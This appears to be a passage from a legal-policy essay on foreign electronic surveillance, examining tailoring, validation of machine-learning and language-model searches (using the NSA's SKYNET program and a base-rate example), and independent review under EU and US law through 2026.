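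Lubin (2018), in *We Only Spy on Foreigners*, starts from how states behave. Surveillance laws commonly give foreigners abroad less protection, and the public seems content with that. Lubin cites an Amnesty International survey, conducted with YouGov's help, of about 15,000 people in 13 countries, in which 45% favored their government monitoring foreign nationals and 26% favored it monitoring citizens. In the United States, the figures were 50% and 20%. One commentator on the survey attributed the gap to people's bias toward their own group, and many human rights advocates consider the legal distinction discriminatory.

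Lubin thinks some of the distinction between foreign and domestic surveillance is defensible on liberal grounds. He points to practical differences between the two, including political and juridical differences, technological differences, and differences in the harm that abuse could cause. For example, an American official who misuses a New Yorker's emails can have her arrested or audited, but he has no such power over a shopkeeper abroad. However, a state can harm people abroad in other ways, such as keeping them off aircraft or, in some places, killing them with drones, so the difference in harm does not always support looser rules for foreigners.

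Lubin's account may support Margulies better than the argument from ISIS does, because it does not depend on an emergency. But it supports less, since a practical obstacle justifies relaxing only the rules it affects. For example, if analysts cannot easily identify a foreign target, a court might accept less evidence about him before a search, but would have no reason to let the NSA keep his messages longer. Lubin wants a separate human rights regime for foreign surveillance, and argues that activists who insist on identical rules are losing the chance to win foreigners any protection.

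### How courts have answered since

The EU's Court of Justice returned to American surveillance in Schrems II (2020) and struck down Privacy Shield, the successor to Safe Harbor. Rubinstein and Margulies (2022), in *EU Privacy Law and U.S. Surveillance*, identify two sets of objections. The first was that American law did not tailor surveillance closely enough to actual threats, because Executive Order 12333 and the foreign affairs prong were so broad, and that the FISC did not approve each selector, such as an email address, in advance. The second was that Privacy Shield sent Europeans' complaints to an ombudsperson whom the US Secretary of State could dismiss, when the court wanted someone independent.

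Both objections are consistent with what Margulies asked for in 2016, since his safeguards include tailoring and independent review. The court gave much less support to his argument for deference. Three months later, in *La Quadrature du Net*, it was more accommodating and recognized that some bulk collection of data about the duration and location of communications might be necessary against grave threats such as terrorism. It still required proportionality and independent review when governments picked targets for real-time surveillance. Rubinstein and Margulies think this decision shows a fuller understanding of the security concerns behind American surveillance. The concession covered metadata but not the content of messages, so it only partly vindicates Margulies.

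By 2022 Margulies was also arguing against American officials who wanted to read Schrems II narrowly. The Commerce Department had stressed that most companies' data did not interest the intelligence agencies. He and Rubinstein replied that a low practical risk did not remove the need to change the law, and that privacy officers inside the agencies could not provide independent review because they answer to the president. They were equally critical of the European Data Protection Board, whose encryption demands would often prevent the recipient from reading the data. The United States later changed its rules through Executive Order 14086, the basis for the current Data Privacy Framework.

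None of this helps the shopkeeper if he writes from Karachi to his cousin and the email never passes through Europe. The Schrems cases concern data that companies send out of the EU. They rest on the Charter and the EU's data protection law and do not interpret the ICCPR.

The European Court of Human Rights came closer to his situation in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, a challenge to GCHQ's cable interception and its receipt of intelligence from the NSA. The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain but not the United States. Article 1 of the Convention refers to people within a state's jurisdiction and doesn't mention territory. In its first judgment in the case, in 2018, the court assumed that the Convention covered people outside Britain because the British government had not disputed it.

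The court's Grand Chamber reconsidered the case in 2021 and largely adopted the kind of deference that Margulies favors. It gave states wide discretion to decide that they need bulk interception, but less in how they run it. It still ruled against Britain because a government minister, rather than someone independent of the executive, had approved the warrants, the warrant applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and analysts could search for an identifiable person without prior internal authorization. The court found no violation in Britain's arrangements for receiving foreign intelligence.

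The judgment also bears on machine searches. The Grand Chamber divided bulk interception into stages, from the first copying of messages through automated selection to examination by an analyst and later use. It held that the right to privacy applies at every stage but that the intrusion grows as the process advances, so the need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst examines someone's messages. This contradicts the state-centric view, because the right to privacy covers the automated stages, and the critics' claim that machine and human access are equivalent. The judgment fits Margulies's position better than either of these. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque thought the majority had conceded far too much by accepting bulk interception in principle.

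In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), the court decided the territorial question it had avoided. The applicants lived in the United States and Germany, and Britain argued that the Convention did not protect them. The court held that the interference with their privacy took place in Britain, where GCHQ intercepted, searched and used the messages. If GCHQ copied the shopkeeper's email from a cable in Cornwall, he could probably bring a complaint on the same basis. He could not bring such a complaint against the NSA under the ICCPR. The United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and when it ratified the treaty it declared that people could not enforce the main articles directly in American courts.

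## The three safeguards and how they have fared

The shopkeeper in Karachi cannot enforce the ICCPR against the NSA, so in practice he depends on the rules the United States makes for its own agencies. Margulies proposes three safeguards for machine searches abroad: tailoring to a compelling purpose, scientific validation and independent review. The US government has adopted versions of the first and third, partly to keep data flowing from Europe. It has done much less about validation, the safeguard that deals most directly with the software.

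### Purposes and tailoring

Tailoring would require an agency to name a serious purpose for a search and to search no more than is necessary for it. This mainly addresses ontological harm, since people have less reason to censor themselves if they know software looks only for a few grave threats. It also reduces consequential harm somewhat, because a search that covers fewer people can mislabel fewer of them.

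President Obama's 2014 directive, Presidential Policy Directive 28, already did part of this. It let agencies use data collected in bulk only against six kinds of threat: espionage and other hostile activity by foreign powers, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, threats to American or allied personnel, and transnational crime, including sanctions evasion. President Biden's Executive Order 14086 largely replaced the directive in October 2022 and kept nearly the same six purposes for bulk data. The order also lists twelve objectives for signals intelligence in general, some of them much broader, such as understanding the intentions of foreign governments or assessing climate change and public health risks.

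The bulk list fits Margulies's word "compelling" fairly well. The longer list fits it less well because it includes climate change, which is a serious problem but a weak reason to search a stranger's mail. However, the order has a stricter general test than the directive. The directive required only that collection be "as tailored as feasible", a standard that Machtiger (2021), in *Fixing PPD-28*, considered difficult to assess concretely. Under the order, collection must be necessary to advance a "validated intelligence priority", meaning one that officials have approved through a set process, and proportionate to that priority.

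A list of purposes does not limit how much an agency collects. An agency that stored every call record in Karachi to look for terrorists could still be within the six purposes. The order tells agencies to prefer targeted collection, but its limits on bulk collection do not cover data that agencies hold briefly for the first technical phase of a targeted operation and then delete. Software can therefore search a large stream of messages for a target's identifiers without triggering those limits. The president can also update the list of bulk purposes in secret, which is one of the complaints in an appeal now before the EU's Court of Justice, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025).

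Autonomous searches are harder to tailor because there is no list of terms to compare with the purpose. An agency could instead limit which records the software reads, which threat it learns to detect and what analysts may do with a score. For example, it could keep religious browsing out of a system that looks for foreign fighters. But leaving out that data may make the scores less accurate, and the software may still infer a person's religion from other records. An agency would have to test the system for both problems, so the first safeguard partly depends on the second.

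### Fifty right and 5,500 wrong

Validation addresses consequential harm. At a minimum, an agency would have to measure how often its software is wrong on cases outside its training data before relying on it. The agency would also have to choose the right measure, because a system can be extremely accurate overall and still be wrong about almost everyone it flags.

In an example with invented figures, software scores 55 million phone users, of whom 100 are real targets. It detects half of the targets and wrongly flags 0.01% of innocent people, which is its false-positive rate.

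| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real targets | 50 | 50 |
| 54,999,900 other users | about 5,500 | about 54,994,400 |

The software classifies 99.99% of users correctly, but only 50 of the roughly 5,550 people it flags are targets, or about one in 111. Targets are so rare that most flags are wrong, because even a tiny error rate produces thousands of mistakes across 55 million people. For half of the flags to be right, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 1.1 million innocent people.

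The example resembles SKYNET, a real program that the NSA described in 2012 slides that The Intercept published in 2015. The program used phone metadata from Pakistan, such as travel patterns and call habits, to look for al-Qaeda couriers. The NSA trained it on data from the phones of a handful of known couriers and from 100,000 other phones, which makes it an autonomous search in the sense used here. Its method, a random forest, builds many decision trees from different samples of the data and combines their votes into a score. According to the slides, one version wrongly flagged 0.18% of users when the NSA set it to miss half the couriers, and a better one wrongly flagged 0.008%. Applied to 55 million people, those rates would produce about 99,000 and 4,400 false flags.

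One slide named Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the highest-scoring phone user among those who had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It gave his employer and also labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. His work included interviewing militants, and a journalist who travels to meet them may well have phone records like a courier's.

Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup (2016) criticized the program in an Ars Technica article whose headline suggested that it might be killing thousands of innocent people. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group told them that there were too few known terrorists to train and test such a model, and that the error rates would be worthless if the NSA had tested it on the same records it learned from. According to the article, the NSA trained the program on six couriers and checked whether it could find a seventh. That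 avoids the mistake Ball described, but seven couriers are still far too few, because finding one more or one fewer would change the measured detection rate by 14 percentage points.

Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian that the program's scores were leads for analysts, and that the slides did not show anyone using the scores as a kill list. He seems right about the slides, and the claim about thousands of deaths went well beyond them. A second check can also make the list much more accurate. If analysts in the illustrative example correctly dismiss 99% of the innocent people and keep 90% of the targets, they end up with 45 targets and 55 innocent people. This is far better than before, although most of the people on the list are still innocent.

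Analysts can reliably catch the software's mistakes only if they have independent evidence. If they look at the same phone records, knowing the software gave someone a high score, they may repeat its mistake. Zaidan's case isn't encouraging, because whoever prepared the slide knew he was a journalist and the al-Qaeda label stayed. Validation should therefore cover the whole process, including how often analysts reject bad leads and what happens to the people flagged in the meantime.

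The United States has no public rule that requires this for machine searches abroad. Order 14086 requires agencies to apply their usual standards of accuracy and objectivity when including personal information in intelligence reports, but it sets no error rate for the software that finds the information. The Biden administration's 2024 framework on AI in national security came closer by requiring agencies to test "high-impact" systems, including some that classify people as suspected terrorists, in realistic conditions before use. But agencies did much of the checking themselves and could waive the requirements, and a president can withdraw such a framework.

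### Testing a language model

SKYNET performed one task, with an error rate that someone could try to measure. But a language model can search for messages, translate them, summarize a suspect's correspondence or suggest whom to investigate next, and it may be reliable at one of these tasks and poor at another.

These models have spread quickly through the agencies. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, the Pentagon gave Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth $200 million in 2025, and the government soon cleared models such as Anthropic's Claude to handle classified information. US forces used Anthropic's models in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and according to later press reports, Claude was essential to American targeting in Iran. The note infers from heavily redacted documents that the NSA and CIA also use language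 models to process Section 702 data, which is likely but unconfirmed.

An agency could validate a model for a particular task. For retrieval, testers could plant invented messages in a copy of the database and count how many relevant ones the model finds and how many irrelevant ones it returns. They would have to repeat the test in Urdu and Pashto, since English results would be weak evidence of how well the model handles the shopkeeper's mail. For summaries, people who know the language could check each statement against the original. An invented sentence about a payment could do as much damage as a mistaken flag, and an analyst who reads only the summary would not notice it.

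The validation results would also go out of date sooner than SKYNET's, because the model may make different errors after a new version is released or the agency changes its instructions. Targets can also write messages meant to mislead the model. If analysts can ask whatever they like, no test set will cover every question. Validation would then have to resemble continuous auditing, with someone regularly rechecking a random sample of the model's work, including messages it passed over.

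The Texas note describes a tradeoff between how well a model predicts and how easily people can explain its decisions. That makes testing more important, because when nobody can explain a particular score, a measured error rate may be the only reason to trust it. The strongest objection is practical, since the agency holds the data, the correct answers are often secret or unknown, and an outsider cannot repeat the test. A validation report is therefore worth little unless somebody independent can examine it.

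### The court Margulies wanted and the one Europe got

Independent review addresses both harms. It can correct a false entry, and it may reassure people who have no other way of knowing whether an agency follows its rules. In 2021 Rubinstein and Margulies pointed out that Directive 28 lacked this safeguard, because it gave the FISC no role and no other independent body made sure the agencies kept to the directive's limits.

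They proposed what they called a hybrid approach to the dispute with Europe. One part borrowed from US export controls, which impose stricter rules on riskier goods and destinations. European and American officials would jointly assess how likely particular kinds of data were to be surveilled, and companies could rely on that assessment. Under the other part, Congress would adopt a presumption against collecting the communications of American companies' foreign employees abroad, and would limit the "foreign affairs" prong of Section 702 to the actions of foreign officials.

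Congress would also create an Algorithmic Rights Court to hear Europeans' complaints. Federal judges with life tenure would preside, and a full-time public advocate would argue against the government. If that proved politically impossible, complaints could go to the FISC, as Kenneth Propp and Peter Swire had suggested on Lawfare, or to an agency whose members the president could not dismiss without cause. Rubinstein and Margulies named the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as possibilities.

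Congress did none of this. Order 14086 and a regulation by the Attorney General created the Data Protection Review Court. eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* recounts that the European Commission relied on the order and the regulation when it approved the Data Privacy Framework in 2023. A European complains through a national data protection authority, and a civil liberties officer in the US intelligence community investigates. The complainant can then ask for review by three judges of the court, which appoints a special advocate to represent his interests. He doesn't have to prove that anyone collected his data, but he never learns whether anyone did. He is told only that either the review found no violation or the court ordered a remedy.

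The review court sits inside the Justice Department, but its judges come from outside the government, serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's approval, partly because he considered the review court insufficiently independent. He lost in September 2025. The General Court examined the judges' actual guarantees and did not require that a statute create them. It also held that bulk collection did not need prior authorization from an independent body, because judicial review afterward was enough.

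Latombe appealed in October 2025. His complaint about prior authorization looks fairly strong, since the European Court of Human Rights had faulted Britain in *Big Brother Watch* for letting a minister approve bulk warrants. In *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, Nash (2025) called the framework politically fragile and noted that the Court of Justice had not yet tested it. Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that the court had still not ruled as of 19 November 2026.

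On 29 June 2026, while the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal by the president. The ruling removes the protection that made the FTC one of Rubinstein and Margulies's fallbacks. In a letter, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the European Data Protection Board asked the Commission to assess whether the ruling affects the framework. American and European officials said at the conference Duball covered that they saw no threat to the framework. The Commission's representative said that the ruling mainly concerns the framework's commercial side, where the FTC polices companies, and has less to do with government access.

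Critics think the ruling also undermines the review court. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, published by noyb, the privacy group that Max Schrems chairs, argues that the court's independence rests on an executive order the president can change at any moment. Christakis, Propp and Swire, in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, answer that *Slaughter* restricts Congress and does not stop the executive from binding itself. They cite the Watergate case *United States v. Nixon*, which held that a Justice Department regulation binds the executive while it remains in force. They add that *Slaughter* left open the position of judges on specialized tribunals and preserved protections for lower-ranking officers.

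Christakis and colleagues have the better reading of *Slaughter*, but noyb's worry doesn't depend entirely on that ruling. The regulation protects a judge from an Attorney General who dislikes a particular decision, but it gives less protection against a president who wants to end the arrangement, even though repealing the regulation requires a public, reasoned procedure. Life-tenured judges under a statute would be safer, but Margulies's preferred court might have been unable to hear many complaints. Christakis and colleagues explain that federal courts can hear only people who show a concrete injury, which the targets of secret surveillance usually cannot do.

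The review court also responds only to complaints. People whom the software has wrongly scored seldom know enough to complain, and the procedure doesn't require the judges to ask how often the software makes that mistake. The shopkeeper can't complain, because only people from countries that the Attorney General has designated may use the court, and Pakistan is not one of them.

### An oversight board without a quorum

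The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board would be better placed to examine the software because it can review a whole program without waiting for a complaint, and its members can see classified material. Executive Order 14086 also encourages the board to check each year how the complaints procedure is working.

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's three Democrats, Travis LeBlanc, Edward Felten and Sharon Bradford Franklin. LeBlanc had objected that the board's XKeyscore review ignored machine learning. According to Hendrix's *Watching the Watchers* (2025), the dismissals left the board with only one member, when it needs three for a quorum. LeBlanc and Felten sued, and Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May that their dismissals were illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025).

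The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling during the government's appeal. It then put the case on hold because of *Slaughter*, according to the case summary *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025). The dispute was still before the court on 13 November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged it to protect the board. The two members could still argue that the board investigates and advises, whereas the FTC makes and enforces rules. *Slaughter* left in place an older principle that a body with only investigative and informative powers in aid of Congress may be independent.

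The remaining member, Beth Williams, has continued to work. PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists a talk she gave to NSA staff in January 2026 about how the board's work and the agency's compliance efforts build public trust. But one member cannot provide the review that Margulies and Rubinstein had in mind, and the president's power to dismiss members would be a problem even if he filled every seat. The General Court's ruling in *Latombe* offers little reassurance, because the court assessed the Commission's decision on the facts of July 2023, before the dismissals.

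### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to set its own limits on how the Pentagon could use its models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to give way, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label it a supply-chain risk, which could cut it off from military work.

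Anthropic's limit on surveillance did not cover foreigners abroad. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to mass surveillance of people in the United States and said that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work. The Texas note reports that the company continued to support such work after the dispute. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and the terms it published ruled out domestic surveillance of US persons but did not cover foreigners abroad either.

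The gap is hard to justify with the reason Amodei gave. He warned that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. A model could do that to the shopkeeper in Karachi as easily as to an American. The practical differences that Lubin points to better support looser limits abroad than no limits at all. Even a contract that covered foreigners would provide only a form of tailoring. Someone outside the company and the Pentagon would still have to test the model for errors and check how analysts used it.
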